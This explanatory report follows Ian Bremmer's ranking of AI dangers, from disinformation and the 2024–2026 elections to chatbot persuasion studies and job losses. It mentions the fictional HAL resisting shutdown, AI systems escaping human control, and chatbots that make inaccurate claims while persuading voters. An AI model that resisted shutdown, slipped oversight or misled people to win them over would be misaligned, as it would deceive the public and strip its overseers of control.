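# Ian Bremmer on AI, disinformation and democracy versus existential risk

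## How Bremmer ranked the dangers of AI up to 2023

Ian Bremmer is an American political scientist who advises governments and companies on political risk. He founded the New York consultancy Eurasia Group in 1998, according to Wikipedia's article *Eurasia Group*. He is president of its subsidiary GZERO Media, which covers international affairs for a general audience. He writes a column for Time and teaches applied geopolitics at Columbia University, according to the magazine's note beside his *The Politics, and Geopolitics, of Artificial Intelligence*. Since January 2023 he has warned repeatedly that AI damages democracy. He has treated the possibility that AI ends humanity as more speculative, which puts him on one side of a long argument about which of AI's dangers deserve attention first.

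That argument depends on a few distinctions. Near-term harms are damage that AI already does or that people expect within a few years, such as disinformation, job loss and cyberattacks. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a pandemic or a major war, which humanity would survive. Existential risk is the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. The damage can come from misuse, in which people use AI to cause harm, or from loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals that their developers and users did not intend, and no one can stop them. Even misuse might cause a catastrophe, or worse, if someone used AI to design a pathogen.

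Bremmer's best-known forecasts appear in Top Risks, a ranked list of ten political risks that Eurasia Group publishes every January. He wrote the 2025 edition with the firm's chairman, Cliff Kupchan, according to GZERO Media's *Ian Bremmer’s Top Risks for 2025* (2025). Eurasia Group's *The Top Risks of 2026* (2026) defines the entries as the political risks "most likely to play out over the course of the year". This definition includes no scale for weighing likelihood against damage, so the ranking depends on the authors' judgement.

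A list built this way favours near-term harms by design. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity over the next fifty years, spread evenly. The chance in any single year is then about 0.2%. A disputed election will rank higher every January, as it should, because Top Risks covers the year ahead. Even someone who thought extinction was the most important problem in the world could leave it off the list. Top Risks is therefore good evidence of what Bremmer expected to happen soon but poor evidence of how he weighed remote dangers, for which one has to look at his other work.

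### Before ChatGPT

On 14 October 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, GZERO Media (2021) posted a short clip in which Bremmer discussed whether to worry about AI. He expected AI to help with many things, especially healthcare, and to displace a lot of low-skilled workers in the near future. He also warned of deepfakes, misinformation, autonomous weapons and the surveillance of ethnic minorities. Deepfakes are audio, images or video that someone makes or alters with AI so that a person appears to say or do something they did not. Misinformation is false content that people spread with or without intent.

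The clip came from a television episode, GZERO World's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and the full episode reveals more about how he thought. Bremmer opened with a story about loss of control, in which HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, tries to kill its crew when they plan to unplug it. But when he returned to HAL a few minutes later, he used it to introduce an autonomous military drone that, according to a United Nations report, had been used in fighting in Libya. His other examples were a fake video of Barack Obama and the Chinese government's use of facial recognition on Uyghurs. In all three cases, people use the technology against other people. After the opening, he did not discuss a machine with its own plans as a danger.

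His guest was Kai-Fu Lee, an AI scientist and investor who had once run Google in China. Lee expected AI to take over routine jobs, those whose tasks need no more than five seconds of thought, and to widen inequality between people, companies and countries. He also said social media companies would not fix themselves, because they can tune their engine to keep people on the app longer, longer use brings in more money, and shareholders expect that money every quarter. Fifteen months later, Eurasia Group used much the same description of the business model as a step in its own argument.

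### Weapons of Mass Disruption

Eurasia Group's Top Risks 2023 ranked AI third, under the title *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2023), which ChatGPT had generated in less than five seconds. The report argued that generative AI, which produces text, images or video from a few sentences of guidance, had removed most of the skill and expense needed to make a convincing fake. Once anyone can make content, its volume rises exponentially, and most citizens can no longer reliably tell fact from fiction. Disinformation, meaning false or misleading content that people spread deliberately, then flourishes and erodes trust, which Eurasia Group regarded as the already weak basis of democracy, commerce and social cohesion. Social media make each step worse because the platforms are privately owned, face little regulation and earn their money by maximising engagement.

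Demagogues gain from this because they can cheaply run large numbers of humanlike bots that promote fringe candidates, spread conspiracy theories and deepen polarisation. Autocrats gain both abroad and at home. Eurasia Group expected Russia to aim new influence operations at NATO countries, with the Polish elections of 2023 as the most obvious target. It expected China to tighten surveillance of its own citizens and to intimidate Chinese-speaking communities overseas. It also expected the trend to show in the early US primaries and the general elections in Spain and Pakistan. To its credit, it named specific elections, so the forecast can be checked.

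Two steps in this argument need more support than Eurasia Group gave them. The first is the step from volume to confusion. A thousandfold increase in fakes changes little if nobody sees them, so Eurasia Group has to assume that social media will deliver them. The claim therefore depends on distribution, which generative AI does not make free. The second is the step from confusion to demagogues. Eurasia Group wrote that the technology would create structural advantages for every political leader, across the political spectrum, which does not explain why demagogues would benefit most. Perhaps politicians who are willing to lie get more out of a tool for producing fakes, and those who want to tear down institutions welcome a loss of trust in them. That is plausible, but Eurasia Group did not argue it, and the elections since 2024 are a better test of it than more reasoning.

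In the forecast, Eurasia Group wrote that Bremmer's own country, the United States, had gone from being the world's principal exporter of democracy when the Berlin Wall fell to being the "principal exporter of tools that undermine democracy" by 2023. The firm blamed the business models behind American growth and did not allege intent. It found it ironic that an open society and free markets had let these technologies spread without guardrails until they threatened the political system that had made them possible. According to GZERO Media's summary of a live talk about the list, Bremmer made the slightly narrower claim that the tools undermine democracy where it is weak.

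The rest of the entry concerns business. Eurasia Group predicted impersonated executives, stock selloffs triggered by fakes, and floods of invented reviews and letters that look like a shift in public opinion. Bremmer expanded on these business risks at a summit in Dubai that February. Warner (2023), in *AI is a 'weapon of mass disruption', Ian Bremmer warns*, reported two of his scenarios. In one, credible bots join a crowd of small investors like the one that drove up GameStop's share price by 1,600% in 2021, and bring down a big company. In the other, someone uses generative AI to run a huge campaign against a new vaccine. He predicted that lawmakers would do nothing effective until one of these problems became a crisis, and would then overreact: "we will hammer it hard, we may break things".

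Eurasia Group did not mention human extinction in the entry, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. Given how the list works, the omission doesn't show how seriously the firm took either one.

### Three horizons

Bremmer took up the remote dangers seven months later. On 16 August 2023 Foreign Affairs published an essay he had written with Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and by then ran a chatbot company, Inflection AI. In his own companion column for GZERO Media, *Can we govern AI before it's too late?*, Bremmer sorted the dangers by when he expected them.

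The nearest dangers Bremmer listed were misinformation that erodes social trust and democracy, surveillance and manipulation of citizens, and new digital or physical weapons. In the longer run, he thought AI could destroy millions of jobs, entrench discrimination and distort decisions through bad feedback loops, or set off an unintended military escalation. He put AGI farthest out, with the "existential (albeit speculative)" peril that such a system might direct, copy and improve itself beyond human control. Putting job loss in the middle group seems to have been Bremmer's own choice, and he later moved it much closer. In the joint essay, the two men called online misinformation a short-term threat and autonomous warfare a plausible medium-term one, but did not include job loss in that sequence.

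This order is chronological, but Bremmer also ranked the dangers by importance in a single sentence. He wrote that some experts worry about an AGI that enslaves humanity, but that for him "the real catastrophic threat" was humans who use ever more powerful tools "for malicious or unintended purposes". Enslavement is an odd example to choose, because people who worry about loss of control mostly worry about extinction or about a humanity that no longer decides anything. Bremmer then took back much of the ranking by adding that it "doesn't really matter" which experts are right, because so little is known about what AI will be able to do that governments should prepare for the worst anyway.

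So he did not dismiss existential risk. In his video *The AI power paradox* (2023), released the day after the essay, he said that some of these technologies would be "existentially threatening", without calling the threat "speculative", though he was speaking off the cuff about why Washington and Beijing need to talk. The fears he attributed to world leaders in the video were much more ordinary: whether they could still hold an election that people believe in, whether they could keep malware and biological weapons away from bad actors, and whether white-collar workers would still have jobs. In 2021 he had worried about the jobs of low-skilled workers.

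The word "speculative" describes the evidence for a danger, not how large the danger is or how much anyone should spend on preventing it. The main dispute between Bremmer and people who put extinction first is whether thin evidence should lower or raise a danger's ranking. His essay with Suleyman contains support for both answers.

### Why AI is hard to govern

The paradox Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) describe in *The AI power paradox* is that AI creates problems for governments and, as it improves, makes those problems harder to solve.

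The first danger is the speed of AI's development. The computing power used to train the largest models had grown tenfold every year for ten years, and Bremmer expected systems that can improve themselves to arrive soon. Legislatures work more slowly; Europe's rules for older digital technologies took a decade or more. AI is also easy to copy. Meta's Llama-1 model leaked onto the internet within days of its release, and within three years of GPT-3's release, open-source teams had matched it with models less than a sixtieth of its size. Nearly all of the technology has both civilian and military uses, and a program for diagnosing diseases might also help someone create one. Outside China, a handful of companies control what the models do and who may use them. Bremmer calls this arrangement "technopolar" because technology firms hold a kind of sovereignty that used to belong to states.

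Rivalry between the United States and China adds to all this. According to the authors, each government fears the other's lead more than any theoretical risk from the technology, so both would regard a pause in development as "foolish unilateral disarmament". The authors did not quite endorse this view, but their proposals assumed it would persist.

From these features they derived five principles, and it is worth asking which dangers each one is for.

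- **Precaution** means preventing harm before it happens, with developers bearing the burden of proof that a system is safe. It matters most for harms that nobody can undo, such as an engineered pandemic or an AGI beyond control.
- **Agility** means rules that can change as fast as the technology. It helps with any danger whose form is still unknown, self-improving systems above all.
- **Inclusiveness** gives companies a seat at the table, while states keep the final veto. It answers the problem of private control and does not address any one harm directly.
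- **Impermeability** means no gaps between countries or along the supply chain, because "a single breakout algorithm could cause untold damage". That fits weapons and runaway systems. It fits disinformation badly, since one more unregulated model adds little to a flood.
- **Targeting** means different tools for different dangers. The authors' own example is that disinformation and AGI need different ones.

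The more severe dangers, including the one that Bremmer called speculative, therefore provide the best support for precaution and impermeability, the two most demanding principles on the list. If false content were the worst that AI could do, it would be hard to justify a regime with no gaps from chip factories to end users. Bremmer and Suleyman wrote that radical uncertainty about the scale and irreversibility of some harms is itself a reason to act early, and that governments should take AGI into account "from the outset".

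But the same passage contains what may be Bremmer's best argument for putting democracy first. He and Suleyman wrote that precaution matters all the more because a democracy weakened by AI may struggle to regulate it afterwards. If a country that cannot agree on facts will also fail to agree on rules for advanced AI, then disinformation does damage in both the short and long term, and a person who cares only about extinction still has a reason to worry about it. However, Bremmer and Suleyman gave the idea one sentence and no evidence, and it depends on the disinformation forecast being true.

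In his video, Bremmer gave precaution a second meaning that is not in the essay. He warned that regulation can itself be dangerous and cut off innovation, and he asked regulators for humility. Read this way, the principle restrains governments as well as developers, which makes it much weaker.

Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman based their proposed institutions on those in finance, where bodies such as the Financial Stability Board watch for threats to the whole system. They called the approach "technoprudentialism". It would need at least a scientific panel on AI modelled on the UN's climate panel, some form of arms control between the United States and China, and a Geotechnology Stability Board that could respond to crises and have extremely dangerous models taken offline.

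### Suleyman's view, and his interests

Suleyman was blunter than Bremmer in 2023. He told MIT Technology Review that "the existential-risk stuff" had been a "completely bonkers distraction" and that there were "like 101 more practical issues", among them privacy, bias and facial recognition (quoted in Confino, 2023, *AI's existential threat is a 'completely bonkers distraction'*). Bremmer's column contains nothing similar, so it would be a mistake to attribute Suleyman's words to both of them.

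Suleyman gave a fuller explanation on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on the world's largest problems. He saw no evidence of a trajectory towards runaway self-improvement that would require a slowdown, and he put that kind of danger about ten years off. He considered misuse the imminent problem. Yet in the same answer he said that he gave "a nontrivial percentage to some kind of existential threat over a decade", and that he took it very seriously. He objected to talk of superintelligence and paperclips (a thought experiment about an AI that ruins everyone by pursuing a trivial goal) partly because, he said, it had put off policymakers for years, while talk of bad actors got their attention. He also wanted limits on AI that rewrites its own code, perhaps with licences like those for anthrax, which suggests that he did not see loss of control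 as only a distraction.

Suleyman had money at stake in this argument, though that does not refute it. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, according to VentureBeat, and he told 80,000 Hours that within eighteen months it would train models a hundred times larger than the leading ones of the day. On his view of the dangers, his own training runs were safe, but it was not safe for others to release powerful future models freely. He admitted that this was "a bit of a total conflict of interest" but said he still believed he was right. His essay with Bremmer also favors companies like Inflection, since they would help make the rules and the proposed stability board would police open-source AI.

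Suleyman joined Microsoft in 2024, after the essay appeared, so the job cannot have shaped it. Fortune (2025) described him in December 2025 as chief executive of Microsoft AI. Microsoft also partners with GZERO Media on Global Stage, a series of public discussions on world affairs. That partnership is more relevant to GZERO's coverage of AI companies, which includes Microsoft.

### Open letters and the United Nations

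Two open letters divided opinion on AI risk in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called for a pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed, according to *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), but it is unclear whether Bremmer did. In May the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, declaring that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center displays only some of the signatories, including Suleyman but not Bremmer. Although he had signed this warning about extinction, Suleyman called the subject a distraction in September.

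Bremmer put his effort into the United Nations instead. In October 2023 the UN formed a High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, and he joined its executive committee. In *What Global AI Governance Must Do*, Bremmer and three fellow committee members, including Artigas, argued that everyone has a stake in safe and equitable AI and asked the public what kinds of governance it wanted. He also served as a rapporteur, as GZERO Media disclosed in its coverage of the body's final report. The World (2024), a public radio programme, reported in September 2024 that he wrote the proposal for an intergovernmental panel on AI in that role, and that most of the General Assembly supported it. Such a panel was the first of the institutions in the Foreign Affairs essay, published thirteen months earlier. Bremmer and Schaake (2024) took the UN's Global Digital Compact as proof that there was still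 hope for multilateralism.

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, is weaker evidence of Bremmer's own ranking. Members took part in a personal capacity, and the report represents a majority consensus that no member had to endorse on every point.

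## The disinformation forecast and the elections since 2024

Eurasia Group (2024) published its next Top Risks list on 8 January, at the start of a year in which about four billion people could vote. AI came fourth, one place lower than in 2023. The entry, *Ungoverned AI*, was mostly about weak regulation. The firm expected governments to agree only on rules that technology companies would accept, to lose interest once AI was no longer in the news, and to break voluntary commitments when doing so benefited them. It also expected the models to develop faster than the rules, as Bremmer and Suleyman had already argued.

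The firm singled out two imminent dangers: disinformation and proliferation, the spread of powerful models to more countries, companies and rogue actors. Eurasia Group predicted that domestic and foreign actors, notably Russia, would use generative AI to influence campaigns, stoke division and undermine trust in democracy "on an unprecedented scale". Although it ranked the AI risk fourth, it wrote that a crisis in global democracy was more likely to come from "AI-created and algorithm-driven disinformation than any other factor". But it also wrote that AI "may or may not have a disruptive impact" on markets or geopolitics that year.

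Bremmer was less guarded in his talks that winter. TED interviewed him on the day the list came out, and The Singju Post published a transcript, *The US vs. Itself*. Asked what to watch in AI, he said he was talking in the near term about bad actors rather than robots taking over. He meant "in particular" those who use disinformation to undermine democracy, and after them the makers of malware, viruses and autonomous weapons. He called the coming election the "Achilles heel" of the United States, a soft target because Americans no longer share an information environment. Later that month he said the country was "moving from disinformation to AI driven disinformation", according to the Hermiston Herald's *AI's biggest risk will be on full display during the 2024 election* (2024).

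This forecast combines three claims: fakes would be plentiful, they would change votes, and they would wear down people's trust in everything they see. Each claim could be true without the others. One fake might swing a close race while a million others swing none, and people may stop trusting video even if no video ever fooled them.

### How many fakes appeared

There were surprisingly few election deepfakes in 2024. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections worldwide. They judged that nobody meant to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to read out what he typed. For each of the other 39, they estimated that a photo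 editor, video editor or voice actor could have made something similar for a few hundred dollars at most.

Seventy-eight is a small number for a year of voting on that scale, though Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the database may have gaps. A German Marshall Fund list that started a few months earlier has 133 entries. The Alan Turing Institute found only 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during the European elections, according to VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election?*. Lists like these include only the fakes that someone noticed, so they miss any that passed as real. Still, the same kind of searching turned up far more fakes made without AI. In the News Literacy Project's collection of falsehoods about the US election, these "cheap fakes" were seven times as common as AI-generated content, and in Bangladesh they were over twenty times as common as deepfakes.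 One American example used stage actors to accuse Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run.

The number of political ads made with AI grew quickly before the US midterms of November 2026. By May, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI, costing about $20 million. By September it had found at least 164, costing just under $80 million, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) that the count reached 220 ads and more than $137 million in October, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle. That is still only a little over 1% of the $10 billion or more that all sides spent on advertising, a total Dale Leal (2026) took from the tracking firm AdImpact in *Political ads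 made with AI break into the midterms campaign*.

So the claim about volume was about two years early, and it emphasised the wrong sources. Eurasia Group had described Russian operatives and large numbers of bots, but candidates and political groups paid for the ads that Wesleyan counted. Republican candidates and pro-Republican groups sponsored 80% of the ads in the September count, and 69% of the ads carried no notice that AI had helped to make them.

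Foreign operations continued alongside the ads. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes an Iranian effort that OpenAI detected and stopped. The operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, some of which published them.

### Whether the fakes changed votes

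The most famous fake of 2024 was a phone call before the New Hampshire primary in which a clone of President Biden's voice asked people not to vote. The man behind it was a Democratic consultant who said he wanted to raise alarms about AI, as Michigan Public (2024) reported, and the Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million. AI generated the voice but did not place the calls, and because the message was a fixed recording, a good impersonator could have made it about as easily. It is unclear whether anyone stayed at home because of the call. Kapoor and Narayanan note that, to be fooled, a voter had to believe the president was calling personally.

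Romania's case is more serious because the Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election in December 2024. The intelligence services had described a coordinated TikTok campaign for Călin Georgescu, the far-right outsider who had come first. GZERO Media's *A look back at the Top Risks of 2024* lists Romania among the places where AI distorted politics that year but does not explain how. The allegations were mainly about networks of accounts and paid influencers used to spread content. Fabricated video was not central to them, so the case fits the "algorithm-driven" part of Eurasia Group's phrase much better than the "AI-created" part.

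Kapoor and Narayanan attribute this pattern to demand. People look for content that fits their beliefs and are less sceptical when they find it. A fake therefore persuades mostly partisans, who already agreed with its message, and its quality hardly matters. Additional fakes compete for the same audience. If this is right, making fakes cheaper changes little, because neither production cost nor quality limited their influence.

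The argument has limits. Kapoor and Narayanan say it fits polarised, close races best, where the main parties can reach voters equally well and partisans already have all the falsehoods they want. The argument also treats voters as the only audience that matters, though a fake that convinces a few legislators doesn't need a mass audience. In Eurasia Group's best example in *Ungoverned AI*, Kremlin propagandists used generative AI to spread fake stories about Volodymyr Zelensky, and Republican lawmakers then cited the stories as reasons to refuse Ukraine more aid.

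*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different explanation for the shortage of deceptive deepfakes. Influencers, political consultants and other creators tended to make their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, because a hidden fake could bring legal trouble or damage their reputation. These risks only deter people with a reputation to protect, so they should hold back a Senate campaign much more than an anonymous foreign operation.

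The 2026 Texas Senate race fits that account. Ken Paxton's campaign ran an ad that works more as a caricature than a forgery. In it, a lifelike AI version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, sits at a desk and rewrites the Book of Genesis so that God is nonbinary. According to Dale Leal, the ad quotes things Talarico really said, but the scene is absurd, and after twenty seconds a notice discloses the use of AI.

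Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the cycle, won. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported that Republican strategists, after heavy losses, thought campaigns were still learning how to use the technology. But the results are weak evidence that the ads failed. Nobody knows what Talarico's margin would have been without them, and a party can lose a national election for many reasons that matter more than 1% of the advertising. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* similarly argues that although the worst predictions for 2024 did not come true, there was too little data to call it the "AI election that wasn't". No one has shown that an AI fake changed a national result, but researchers have not measured the effect well enough to rule out a small one in a close race.

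### Persuasion by conversation

AI might also change votes by arguing with voters. Two studies published in December 2025, one in Science and one in Nature, tested whether a chatbot can change people's political opinions this way.

In the larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom and had 19 language models argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements on the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation. The average version they tested moved opinion by 9.4 points. Conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message the same model wrote, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. A month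 later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The researchers then examined what made a model persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the person, which many people fear most, never added more than one point. Using ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points. Training a model specifically to persuade could add more. In one method, a second model predicted which of at least twelve possible replies would shift the person's opinion most, and the chatbot sent that one. This raised a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a group with little money could also build a persuasive chatbot.

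The most persuasive instruction was to pack the conversation with facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain request to be persuasive. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed that instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with every setting chosen for persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

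The falsehoods themselves did not seem to help persuade people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims. This differs from disinformation, which relies on falsehoods to persuade.

In the Nature study, which Vargiu and Nai (2025) describe in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for that candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect lasted a month. Chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told them to stick to facts. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shifts reached double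 digits, perhaps because fewer people had a settled view. Vargiu and Nai compare these results with political advertising, which they estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because someone whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 23 points would still vote for Trump.

Persuasion of this kind has little in common with the flood of fakes that Bremmer described in 2023. A fake misrepresents an event and can work at a glance on someone who never asked to see it, whereas a chatbot makes arguments, answers objections and needs several minutes of a person's attention. In the Nature study, chatbots worked best on people who opposed the candidate, whom a fake is least likely to convince, so the argument from demand does not apply to them. Labels would not do much good either, since the participants Nature Asia (2025) describes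 already knew that an AI would try to persuade them. The humanlike bots in Eurasia Group's 2023 forecast come closest to this kind of persuasion, but the firm was worried about how many there would be.

Lack of attention limits chatbots' political influence. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people will sit through a long, demanding political argument with a machine unless they are paid. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites Pew figures in which only 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. People who asked chatbots about politics mostly wanted facts, such as the election date, and seldom asked whom to vote for.

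AI's ability to persuade is no longer much of a limit. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and found the AI more persuasive. It also cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. If so, persuaders no longer have to wait for voters to open a chatbot.

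### Not knowing what is real

The claim that fakes wear down trust is the hardest of the three to test. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reported that experts worry voters will start to doubt things that are real, but this worry doesn't show that trust has fallen. Kapoor and Narayanan, who reject most of the alarm about AI and elections, accept one version of the claim, the "liar's dividend", in which powerful people can dismiss genuine but embarrassing recordings as AI-generated. Eurasia Group predicted in 2024 that combatants and their backers would use fakes to discredit real evidence in wars.

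Chatbots are not much help to voters who are unsure whether something is real. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Ahmed reports that they consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but that most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves.

Even if a survey found that trust had fallen since 2022, it would be hard to blame AI. Bremmer said in the TED interview that American institutions had been losing legitimacy for decades, and he called Trump a symptom of that. The fall since 2022 may be a continuation of this decline, which began long before generative AI. To separate the effect of AI from the older decline, researchers would have to compare people who see many fakes with similar people who see few.

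Bremmer does not appear to have publicly revised his forecast for the 2024 elections. GZERO Media's review that December, which seems to be by Willis Sparks, a long-time contributor to Top Risks, said that AI technologies "remain in their infancy" and that far greater disruptions were surely still ahead. This postpones the prediction. The review makes a better point about the US election, suggesting that the damage might have been worse if Trump had not won clearly enough for Democrats to accept the result. A disputed US count would have been a much harder test of whether fakes matter.

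In *AI Unbound*, part of Top Risks 2025, Eurasia Group described its 2024 entry as a warning that efforts to build guardrails for AI would fall short. That part of the forecast has held up well, but it doesn't prove the claim that AI disinformation was the most likely cause of a crisis in democracy.

Part of Bremmer's account of the harm has always depended less on elections. At the Paris Peace Forum in 2023 he said that authoritarian states tell their citizens what to believe, whereas "in democracies, you increasingly don't know what to believe", according to GZERO Media's *How are emerging technologies helping to shape democracy?*. He said this before the 2024 elections, so he did not invent it to rescue a failed forecast. At Davos in January 2026 he made a similar point about social media, which he thought had left people with "far more radicalism" and "far less responsibility and accountability",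 as quoted in GZERO Media's *Will AI change the balance of power in the world?* (2026). Both remarks could be true even if no fake ever changed a vote, but they are much harder to check than a forecast about particular elections.

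## Jobs, inequality and dependence on AI, 2025 to 2026

Bremmer used to be fairly relaxed about jobs. In an earlier GZERO Media video, *The geopolitics of AI*, he said he was "not particularly worried" about displacement across the whole economy, because new jobs and more productive old ones would outweigh the losses. He still wanted policies to help people through the change, since the gains and losses would come at the same time. This fits his August 2023 column, which put the loss of millions of jobs in the longer run.

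GZERO Media also published a comparison of the workers AI would displace with the Americans whose factory jobs went to China or Mexico in the 1980s and 1990s. Offshoring raised living standards for most people in the world, but that did little to help those who lost their jobs. Coders, paralegals and financial analysts might be the next to lose theirs.

In a summary of a segment in which Bremmer discussed AI and work, GZERO Media cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would add $7 trillion to global GDP over ten years. It also misstated a January 2024 estimate by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), writing that the IMF expected AI to harm 40% of all jobs. The IMF had estimated that AI would affect about 40% of jobs, replacing some and making others more productive.

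### Two to three years

Bremmer gave a much shorter timetable in *The Politics, and Geopolitics, of AI*, an essay that Time published online on 12 August 2025 and printed in its 8 September issue as *AI will reshape politics globally*. He wrote that AI might be doing the work of researchers, paralegals, accountants, analysts, graphic designers and anyone in an entry-level desk job in "just two to three years". He added that driverless vehicles would put truck, bus and taxi drivers out of work too. He also reported experts' view that AI agents that could do complex workplace tasks were about a year away. That was roughly right, at least for programming. By late 2026, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

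In the essay, Bremmer also expected most employers to put off replacing large numbers of people with AI for as long as they could, until the next downturn forced them to cut costs. This has some precedent. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* that nearly all the decline in routine American jobs since the 1980s happened around recessions. If AI follows the same pattern, a few years of stable employment would be weak evidence that jobs are safe.

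Bremmer pointed to the American dockworkers' strike of autumn 2024, which was partly about protection against automation, as an early sign of the political reaction. The agreement that ended the strike did not fully settle the automation issue. He expected far more populism to follow.

Five months later he sounded less sure about the timing. In Eurasia Group's *Top Risks 2026* (2026), he and Cliff Kupchan wrote that mass replacement of workers "doesn't appear imminent, even if it may come later". The two statements are just about compatible, because *Top Risks* covers a single year and the deadline in *Time* falls between August 2027 and August 2028, but together they leave it unclear how worried readers should be.

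### From lost jobs to weaker democracies

Bremmer makes his argument about jobs and democracy in parts, across several essays and appearances. The combined argument is that AI enriches some people and displaces others, the displaced become angry, some of them migrate or turn to radical politics, and democracies weaken as a result.

Bremmer addressed the subject most fully at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, where he asked whether the world would see "a rapid expansion of inequality between haves and have-nots". According to a paraphrase by GZERO Media, he also warned that an unchecked rollout of AI could increase dislocation, migration and radicalism. He raised these outcomes as possibilities rather than forecasts.

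Top Risks 2026 reports that AI-linked shares produced nearly 75% of the US stock market's gains in 2025, and that the wealthiest 10% of Americans own 85% of all shares. The boom has therefore mostly benefited the wealthy. Two careful studies from 2025 differ on whether AI has also taken people's jobs.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), used monthly records from ADP, a large American payroll company, covering millions of workers up to July 2025. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and tracked employment in each group by age. After late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. Employment of software developers of that age fell by almost 20% from its peak. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses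 were concentrated in jobs where AI tends to automate the work, and pay hardly changed.

The 13% is a gap between groups, not the share of these jobs that disappeared. The researchers compared workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of shocks that hit everyone there equally, but not of shocks that fall mainly on junior staff. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just as technology companies were ending a hiring spree, and companies were likely to respond by hiring fewer new programmers. However, the pattern remained when the researchers left out technology firms, which makes this explanation less convincing.

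In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the 11 Danish occupations they studied, all of which chatbots could plausibly change. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and again in 2024. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared how these changed for workers who had adopted chatbots and workers who had not. The estimates ruled out an average effect larger than 1%. Users saved about 3% of their working time.

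Both results could be right. An employer who needs fewer people will usually stop hiring before dismissing anyone, and a survey of people in work is a poor way to find graduates who never got a job. The Danish data also end in 2024. By mid-2025, AI had probably kept some young Americans from starting careers in exposed professions, but had not caused mass displacement. Neither study covers the much more capable agents of 2026, so they can't show whether Bremmer's two to three years was too short.

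Americans are already angry about AI, but mostly for reasons other than lost jobs. GZERO Media's *Lack of AI governance is a real threat* (2026), a summary of a video from 31 August, attributes their hostility to data centres, energy costs and distrust of the technology executives who gain most from the building boom. Critics also connect President Trump with the billionaires who backed him. The summary doesn't mention lost jobs as a cause, but it does include disinformation, with Chinese bot farms confusing the debate about AI. Bremmer once gave disinformation a larger role.

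The best evidence on whether large-scale job losses push voters towards the extremes comes from the factory closures that GZERO used as its comparison. In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), David Autor, David Dorn and colleagues studied American elections from 2000 to 2016 and found that places more exposed to import competition moved away from moderates. Mostly white areas became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, and majority-minority areas to elect liberal Democrats. The researchers called this evidence strong but not definitive.

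AI may not repeat that history. Imports ruined particular towns, where every voter could see the empty factory, while young accountants and programmers who cannot find work are scattered across large cities. But office workers are numerous, educated and good at making themselves heard, so their anger might have more political effect.

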